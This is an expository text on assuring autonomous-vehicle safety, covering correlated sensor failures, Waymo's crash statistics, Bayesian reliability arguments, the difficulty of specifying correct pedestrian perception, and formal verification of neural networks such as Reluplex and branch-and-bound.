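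Testing can't easily show whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in billions of hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still not reveal a joint failure. An engineer could bound the joint rate directly, but that requires a test lasting three divided by the joint rate, or 30 million hours in this case, and redundancy was supposed to make such a long test unnecessary.

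In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, versions would tend to fail together even if the programmers had never influenced each other, because some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail too.

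Their explanation can be put in a formula. Let a and b be the chances that channel A and channel B fail in a particular situation. Both vary from one situation to the next, and even if the channels are independent within each situation,

P(both fail) = (average of a) · (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels. Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 200 happens in thick fog, that camera and lidar each miss 20% of pedestrians in fog, and that neither ever misses one in clear air. Each still misses one in a thousand overall. But both miss 4% of the pedestrians in fog, which is one encounter in 5,000, or 200 times the figure from multiplication.

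The covariance can also be negative. Darkness makes a camera's job harder but matters little to a lidar, which supplies its own light. If the situations that are hard for one sensor were always easy for the other, the two would fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor. Littlewood and Strigini accept that diversity improves reliability, but the experiments show much less improvement than independent failures would give. Sensors also usually feed shared software. In the Tempe crash, both radar and lidar detected the woman, but the program that interpreted their data failed to predict her path.

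### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
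|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury figures work out to about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties and excludes freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

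The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar figure after examining about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The study wasn't fully independent, because it relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

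The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because, Waymo says, its cars share the road with them. That is fair for judging whether the streets have become safer. Waymo's cars would probably compare less well with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

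For deaths, the record is still too short. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result and doesn't publish a separate comparison. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers, but that could hide quite different death rates. By coincidence, 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. Had nobody died in any crash during those miles, they would support a ceiling of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a hair above the human figure of 1.09. A single death would raise the ceiling to 1.75. (Even this comparison is rough, because the human figure is a national average that includes freeways and country roads.)

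Waymo also cites a simulation study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have. The study can't show whether the software makes fatal errors that a human driver never would, because crashes between human drivers don't include such errors.

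### What the record leaves open

Waymo's driving record establishes that its cars, on the streets where they operated and with the software they ran at the time, were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. That record can be used to predict future safety only if future conditions resemble past ones. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, doubts that they will, because every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates previous experience. Strigini, who took part in the same discussion, agrees that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. He still finds calculations based on that assumption useful, because if the evidence cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, it cannot support it in practice.

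Waymo's figures pool the miles from all its software releases. The company says that splitting them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are reasonable, but pooling could hide a bad release among hundreds of millions of good miles. Waymo uses a separate internal process, with its own tests and acceptance criteria, to make decisions about new releases.

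Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to new roads. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. Its cars have had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there, while the local benchmark implies about 56. But Atlanta resembles the other cities in important ways. None gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has too few miles on them. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes before the November recall.

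An average can also hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. A situation that occurs once in a million miles has happened to Waymo's fleet about 271 times. Even if the cars had handled it correctly every time, their true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 1.1%, at 95% confidence. If they had caused an injury in 5% of cases, that would have added about 14 crashes and raised the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, still far below the human rate. Koopman calls such concentrations of danger "risk hot-spots" and argues that they affect whether people accept the technology, regardless of the net figures.

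Waymo's crash data already show differences between types of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes. The counts don't show which vehicle hit the other.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so that easy miles don't hide a high failure rate in hard situations, as they can in an overall average. However, each estimate then has less data behind it, and someone has to decide in advance which situations to separate.

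No driving record can justify the decision to launch a driverless service. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the record could not have ruled out a rate of about 15 deaths per 100 million miles, some 14 times the human rate. The decision seems to have turned out well, but the evidence for it at the time had to come from something other than miles driven.

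### Adding miles to what is already known

Strigini and his colleagues think the calculation should also include evidence from simulations, design reviews and safety mechanisms, which developers use before putting any car on the road. Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if only its mileage were known. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines both kinds of evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

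Assessors begin by stating how confident they are, before any road testing, that the car meets an ambitious goal. In the worked example, the goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate p. The assessors don't have to say anything about how likely other rates are. The method looks for the least favourable set of beliefs that fits what they did say, which turns out to be that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than a human driver. After n miles without a death,

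odds that the car is good = starting odds · e^((p − ε) · n)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Assessors who start out 90% confident have odds of 9 to 1, so they need to roughly double their odds, which takes 69 million miles. Assessors who start out 10% confident have odds of 1 to 9 and need to increase them 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

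The reduction in miles comes entirely from the starting confidence. Someone who begins 95% sure needs no test miles. Starting out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than people is a lot to claim before it has ever driven on a public road. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued in 1993 that anyone who wants to end up very confident after a feasible amount of testing has to begin very confident, and needs scientific grounds for that initial confidence.

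A death also weakens the case for safety much more under this approach. The assessors who started with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. The method has to allow for the possibility that a good car is close to perfect. A near-perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death counts heavily against the belief that the car is good.

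The same method gives a partial answer to Koopman's worry about updates. Suppose the old software has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own to support the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so it would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. If Koopman is right that updates may come weekly, most versions would be replaced before they had driven enough miles to support the claim.

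Companies can limit the danger while they wait. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys a car in stages. Early on, the company exposes few people to the car and makes a safety claim that covers only a short period ahead. Each stage without a failure supports a somewhat larger next stage.

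Bayesian methods still require checking the assumptions about the miles. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after very many failure-free tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer compatible with an assessor's beliefs. Miles are not independent when a fleet repeats similar trips with identical software.

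Formal proof could supply some of the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, much like the backup controller in the Simplex architecture. But the subsystem has to determine when to stop the car. If that depends on recognising a person in the road, the engineers have to define correct recognition before they can prove anything about it.

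## Why correct perception is hard to specify

A sorting program has a specification that fits on one line. For an input list a and an output list b,

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and b contains exactly the same items as a

Both halves of the specification are needed, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. Together they determine whether any output is correct, whatever method the program uses. The equivalent specification for a pedestrian detector would be "for every image, the output is 'yes' exactly when the image shows a pedestrian". A verifier can't use that, because the program receives each image as a grid of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which grids show a pedestrian.

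### Definitions tried on hard cases

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, considered what such a definition might look like. One candidate is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. It does badly on awkward cases:

| In front of the camera | Is a pedestrian there? | Does the picture fit the definition? |
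|---|---|---|
| A person in a wheelchair | yes | no |
| A person pushing a bicycle that hides one leg | yes | no |
| A child behind a parked car, with only the head showing | yes | no |
| A life-size poster of a person on a bus shelter | no | yes |
| A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window | not at that spot | yes |

The wheelchair is Salay and Czarnecki's own example. They offer the definition only as a condition that makes something very likely a pedestrian, and they pair it with a condition that nearly every pedestrian meets, being less than 8 feet tall. (Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches.) A height limit would stop a car from mistaking a lamp post for a person, but it wouldn't rule out a dustbin. They also suggest using context, such as by excluding figures in shop windows, which may be mannequins. That would exclude the reflection too, but context wouldn't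 exclude the poster, because it hangs where people wait for buses.

Even a definition that handled every case in the table would rely on "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", and nobody can define those over pixel values either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They point to wire-frame models of the body as a partial answer, since software can fit a wire frame to an image, but such models still learn partly from examples.

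No definition of correct perception based on a single image can cover every case. A realistic poster of a person and a real person can produce the same pixels, so any rule that assigns one answer to those pixels will be wrong in one of the two cases. Lidar can tell them apart because the poster is flat. But neither a camera nor lidar can detect a child completely hidden behind a parked car. A specification therefore has to state how much of the child must be visible before a miss counts as an error. If a shoe is too little and a whole head is enough, someone has to pick a point in between, and it's hard to see what in the image could justify the choice.

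### The task, the method and the data

The difficulty comes from the task rather than from the use of neural networks. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would need the same missing definition to prove it correct. A neural network can have a clear specification if its task is well defined. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) cites a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Its inputs are quantities such as the position of the other aircraft, so researchers could write safety requirements as inequalities between numbers, and they proved that the network meets several of them.

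The lack of an explicit rule is also why developers use learning for perception, as *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out. Banning neural networks from cars would not provide one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) goes further and suggests that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". It cites evidence that rules alone cannot capture human categories such as "pedestrian", which also need examples. That may be right, but a verifier cannot prove perception correct without a definition, whether the definition is impossible or just hasn't been written.

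Many developers treat labelled data as the specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that defining a training set is the only way to fully specify perception. A training set does give the right answer for each image in it. But a specification is valuable for safety because it covers cases that nobody has listed, possibly infinitely many, and Salay and Czarnecki object that a finite set of examples can't do that. Training doesn't count as verification either, because it leaves the network's output on other images unconstrained.

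Researchers who verify networks usually require every image within a small distance of a labelled image to get the same label. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) checked whether this requirement covers unseen images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest distance used in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were considerably further apart than that. A proof about the regions around all the training images would therefore not have covered any of the test images, which were new to the network.

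The labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is labeled 7 but looks like a 1. If the data is the specification, the answer "1" counts as an error.

### What 99.9% accuracy leaves out

High accuracy on labelled images is a poor substitute for a definition of correctness, because accuracy doesn't depend on whether errors come one at a time or in a row. A camera that takes 10 frames a second supplies 36,000 an hour, so a component that is right 99.9% of the time gets 36 of them wrong. Isolated errors will hardly affect emergency braking, because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. But if all 36 come in a row, a car at 20 metres per second covers 72 metres without a correct picture of the road.

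Accuracy is even less informative about rare events. Suppose that in an hour of driving a pedestrian is in the car's way for 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames. A component that never reports a pedestrian gets only those frames wrong, so it also scores 99.9%.

Counting misses separately from false alarms would expose that component, but a miss rate still treats all misses alike. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues note in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020) that misclassifying a pedestrian in front of the car can matter far more than misclassifying a house some way from the street. An engineer could give the dangerous errors more weight, but the danger depends on speed and distance, as with the emergency brake's ten missed frames, and a label such as "pedestrian" doesn't include either.

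### Requirements based on what people can see

Human drivers recognise pedestrians without needing a definition of one, so perhaps their judgement can be used instead. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

To make this precise, the researchers had to measure how much a change matters to the human eye, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photo and improve a dark one. Their scale, which uses existing formulas for image quality, starts at 0 for changes that people can't notice or that improve the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture degrades. They recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them photos for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether there was a car. Some photos were originals, and others had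 one of eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast. For each change, the researchers estimated the point on the scale at which people's accuracy began to drop, which was 0.84 for frost.

A vision component meets the requirement for frost if it is at least as accurate on photos with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The gaps were often small. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, dropped from 99.53% on the originals to 99.08% with added noise.

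This requirement improves on small regions around training images. It covers changes that people can see and that occur outdoors, and it doesn't require anyone to define a car. But it compares two averages, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. In one of the researchers' examples, a classifier passes when it gets a third of the original photos right and a third of the versions with altered brightness. They also define a variant that needs no labels and requires only that the classifier give the same answer before and after the change, so a component that always mistook cyclists for letterboxes could satisfy it.

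The thresholds hold only for the kind of images that people saw in the experiment. For frost, the threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on smaller, blurrier pictures. The eight changes do not include a blocked view, such as a parked car in front of a child. Because Hu and colleagues check a component on a sample of images, a pass gives statistical confidence that it meets the requirement but does not prove it for all cases. A standard based on human sight also sets no requirement where people see badly, such as on an unlit road, though a car with lidar ought to do better there.

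### Letting a simulator define the pedestrian

A simulator knows what it has drawn. To produce a street scene, it starts from a list s of settings, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather, and turns them into an image g(s). Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using those settings as the definition. If p is the perception network, they require that for every possible list of settings

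‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The formula requires the network to recover the settings from the image to within a small error ε. Engineers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as decoration, and require only the pedestrians and their positions. The formula covers every scene the simulator can draw, not just a set of test images.

The completely hidden child also makes this formula impossible for any network to satisfy. If two lists of settings differ only in whether a child stands hidden behind a parked car, the simulator draws the same image for both. The network therefore gives the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong. The formula could require the network to detect only visible pedestrians, but that again raises the question of how much of a pedestrian has to show. A simulator at least makes that question precise, because it can count the pixels that belong to the child.

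The formula also defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one. If the simulator's programmers left out wheelchairs, a proof would not cover people who use them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that the images must be realistic and varied enough, but they have no formal way to establish this.

They had not yet tried the idea on a real simulator. A verifier would need the simulator expressed as logical formulas, and they left that for later. Their demonstration uses small black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network should raise an alarm if any white pixel lies in the bottom half. As they acknowledge, such an obstacle already has a formal definition, so the example tests the verification tools but not the harder problem of obstacles that lack one.

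### Specifications from trained networks

Another approach is to extract a specification from a network that already performs the task. Each unit in a typical network is either on, with a positive output, or off. Geng and colleagues looked for units that were on in at least 99% of the training images of a given digit, or off in at least 99% of them. They used this pattern as a specification. For the digit 1, they proved that the network outputs 1 for every possible input that produces the pattern.

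The pattern appeared in 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), while regions around the training images covered none of them. The patterns for the other digits were less common, with the lowest rate, 71%, for the digit 8. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) later looks for the smallest pattern that still allows a proof, because a pattern with fewer conditions matches more images.

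The specification comes from the network it is meant to check. The proof shows that inputs which produce a certain internal state get the label 1, but not that those inputs are actually ones. If a pedestrian detector had learned to treat people and mannequins alike, both could produce the same pattern, and a proof would confirm that both are labeled as pedestrians. The patterns help determine how consistently a network behaves, but checking whether it behaves correctly still depends on the labels.

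An independent source of requirements would avoid the circularity. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives requirements from conventional algorithms that already do the neural network's job, for tasks such as controlling traffic on a computer network. Perception has no conventional algorithm good enough to derive requirements from.

Vision-language models look like a better candidate because they learn from images and their captions, which connects pixels to words. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) used one called CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP lets an engineer write requirements such as "if the network answers 'truck', the image must fit 'wheels' better than 'ears'". The paper used a linear formula to translate the tested network's internal representation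 of an image into CLIP's. A solver could then check each requirement in seconds.

The proof holds only if CLIP's scores match what people mean by the words, which the researchers could check only statistically. The translation step can also carry the tested network's mistakes into CLIP's answers, so the check can miss them. In one case, the tested network mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the photo directly, but answered "ship" when it received the translated version from the tested network.

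Mangal and colleagues also had to decide which inputs a proof should cover. Most grids of pixel values are meaningless noise, and a requirement that includes them will usually fail for uninteresting reasons. Nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images mathematically, so they approximated that set with a box around the internal values that the network produced for images in their dataset.

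They expect larger vision-language models to give better readings of each concept, which seems likely. A model that reliably distinguished posters from people would help greatly in testing, because it could label millions of images that no person has time to examine. But it would not supply the missing definition, because the model is itself a learned perception component, and proving that it recognises pedestrians correctly would require a specification of a pedestrian. The 2026 proof by Akinwande and colleagues about a small emergency brake doesn't need one, because its requirement is that the car stops in time and includes no description of what an obstacle looks like.

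### Requirements on the whole car

Seshia and colleagues had already recommended this approach, and *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a testing tool built around it. In one simulation, as in Seshia's example, a car has to change lanes to get around a broken-down vehicle, but here the network estimates the distance to some traffic cones. The car is required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the lane change. The tool varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

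The simulator had the position of every object, so it could detect the crash as a failure without anyone defining a cone in terms of pixel values. The tool searches for failures and doesn't prove their absence, but the same kind of requirement can be used in a proof.

The awkward cases look much easier to handle at this level. It doesn't matter whether the software labels a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian or a cyclist, as long as the car doesn't hit them. Braking hard for a poster violates a separate requirement to avoid needless emergency stops. No perception component can report a child completely hidden behind a parked car, but a car can pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop if a child steps out. How much of the child must be visible then depends on the car's speed and braking distance, so that threshold no longer has to be arbitrary.

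Engineers can sometimes simplify the specification further by requiring more than they need. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a car that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, and that programmers can write an obstacle detector for lidar or radar without machine learning. Jackson and colleagues designed a similar safety monitor. The main driving software, which may include neural networks, must justify each proposed action with a selection of lidar readings. The lidar unit digitally signs its readings so that the software can't alter them. Each reading shows that nothing blocks the straight line from the sensor to the point where the light bounced back. If the readings cover the car's path densely enough, the path can't contain an obstacle above a certain size.

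The monitor only has to check this, so it can be simple enough to verify. It doesn't need to recognise snow, because the driving software can select readings that passed between the flakes.

The drawback is that the car treats everything solid in the same way. It may brake for a large cardboard box that it could safely drive over. Even when the path is clear, someone may be about to step into it, which the software failed to predict in the Tempe crash. Salay and Czarnecki add that if a car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which of them is a person.

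Traffic rules depend on categories of objects. A driver has to wait for a pedestrian at a crossing but not for a dustbin, and for a school bus with flashing lights but not for an ordinary bus. A requirement on the whole car can refer to these objects without mentioning pixels, but someone still has to decide which objects to list. Marko and colleagues start such a list with cars, bikes, pedestrians and wheelchairs, and ask when it would be complete enough. Appearances also change, as when people started wearing masks during the pandemic.

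A requirement on the whole car also gives little guidance to the engineers who build its perception component. They can't determine from "never come within 5 metres of an obstacle" whether a distance estimate may be off by one metre or ten, or for how many frames in a row the network may miss an obstacle. Someone has to work out those limits from the car's speed, its brakes and the rest of its software.

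## What can be proved about a neural network's outputs

Suppose the engineers decide that the emergency brake can tolerate an error of one metre in a distance estimate. They can't prove that the network stays within that limit for every image, because nobody can write the true distance as a formula over pixel values. But they can take one image with a measured distance and ask how much the estimate can change when the pixels change slightly. A verifier can work on that question because it involves only the network's arithmetic.

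### Local robustness and adversarial examples

Write an image x₀ as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A network that assigns labels computes a score f_j(x) for each label j and outputs the label with the highest score. If it outputs label c for x₀, it is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε when

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

For a network that outputs a distance, the condition becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for some tolerance δ. Researchers call the set of allowed images a ball. In the three-input scheme, S is the network, E is the ball, and Φ is the requirement that the label doesn't change. A large part of the definition's appeal is that it doesn't require a description of what a pedestrian looks like.

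Even a small ball contains far more images than anyone could test. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, each usually one of 256 brightness levels. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the ball contains up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

An image in the ball that gets a different label is an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such images in 2013, when they found that changes too small to see could make a good image classifier give wrong labels. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a year later, a network labelled a photo a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change.

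Their method applies the calculus of training to the pixels instead of the weights. It works out how the loss L changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x = x₀ + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Small changes to an image's pixels have a large effect when they all push a unit's total in the same direction. For example, a unit might have 3,072 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel might change by 1/255. If every change raises the total, it rises by 3,072 · 0.1 / 255 ≈ 1.2. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.02. A network can therefore pass tests with random noise even though an attacker can fool it easily.

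Attacks also work on physical objects. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their target network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames.

A typical local robustness proof wouldn't cover the stop sign with stickers, although people often cite it as a reason to prove local robustness. The stickers change few pixels, but they change them a lot. Turning a red pixel white moves two of its three colour values by nearly the full range, so the ball would need a radius close to 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. A verifier could let only the pixels under the stickers vary freely, but someone would have to fix the stickers' position in advance, and the whole picture also changes as the car approaches.

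### Passing ranges through a network

To prove local robustness, a verifier needs limits on the scores over the whole ball. The simplest way to get them is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. The "replace a negative total with zero" step has a name, ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

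y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0 − 1 = −1 and largest at 1 − 0 = 1. The other difference has the same range. ReLU turns each range into 0 to 1, and adding the two gives

0 ≤ y ≤ 2

The true maximum is 1, because y is the gap between the two inputs. The bound of 2 is valid but loose. Reaching it would require x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 for the left-hand unit and the reverse for the other, which is impossible because they share the same inputs. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each unit without recording this dependence. The verifier therefore could not confirm a requirement such as y ≤ 1.5, although it is true.

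Splitting the inputs into two cases recovers the lost information. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the right-hand unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. When x₁ ≤ x₂, the left-hand unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.

Within each case, every unit is fixed as on or off, so the network is a linear formula, which is easy to maximise. But the number of cases can grow exponentially. If n copies of this network are placed side by side, each with its own pair of inputs, and their outputs are added, the true maximum of the sum is n and the interval bound is 2n. Each split removes the slack from only one copy, so a verifier that relies on intervals and splitting must split every copy to prove that the sum is at most n. Each split doubles the number of cases, so n copies require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 copies.

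### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A person can see that the copies don't interact and treat them one at a time. A verifier can get the same result without splitting if it replaces intervals with straight lines. Suppose a unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its two end values:

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

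In the two-input network, l = −1 and u = 1, so each unit is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting the two differences gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. For n copies, the same calculation gives a bound of n in one pass. This technique, called linear relaxation, gives tighter bounds than intervals because its bounds are still formulas in x₁ and x₂, so the verifier can account for one unit's output rising as another's falls.

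It isn't always exact. Change the network slightly, with the same range for the inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is still 1, but the lines give y ≤ x₁ + ½, which can be as large as 1.5. To prove y ≤ 1.2, a verifier has to combine the lines with some splitting:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit is off. The line for the first unit gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, so this case needs no further work.
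- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit equals x₁ − x₂, and the bound is still 1.5. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. With the first unit on, y = 2x₁ − 1. With it off, y = x₁ − x₂. Neither exceeds 1.

The two units could have required four cases, but the proof needed only three. This method is called branch-and-bound, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it as the state-of-the-art approach. In a network of 300 units, settling a case after the first split avoids checking up to 2²⁹⁹ cases below it.

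Many units never need to be split. If a unit's total stays positive or stays negative over the whole ball, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. This is true of more units when the ball is smaller, so the difficulty of a proof depends on the radius as well as the size of the network, and a huge network can be easy to verify if the ball is tiny.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks of 300 units each by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for its total and one for its output, and searches for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy every constraint. During the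 search, a pair of variables may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. Reluplex repairs these pairs one at a time, and only occasionally splits a unit into on and off cases. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the requirement holds.

The tests used 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite these networks as an example of a well-defined task. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and scores five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can stay on course, and the other four are turns.

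One requirement is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. An engineer can write this as a few inequalities on the inputs and one condition on the outputs, and a pilot can read it and agree that it is right. Katz and colleagues proved several requirements of this kind, as well as local robustness at certain inputs.

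The networks also suited proof because the right answers already existed. The networks were trained to reproduce a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which held those answers but was too large for the aircraft's computer. A pedestrian detector has no such table. The proofs did not cover whether the five numbers were accurate. If the aircraft's sensors report the wrong position for the intruder, the network can meet every requirement and still advise the wrong turn.

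Checking the requirements on these networks has become much faster since 2017, when it took anywhere from seconds to days and some checks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

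### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists.

A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "a or not b or c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and build a unit for that condition:

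max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

The unit outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units for each variable, combined as max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), rule out inputs between 0 and 1, because for a from 0 to 1 this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, and it can reach zero exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole list. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output is always above zero could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems in a similar way, because their correct answers are known in advance and can be used to detect faulty verifiers.

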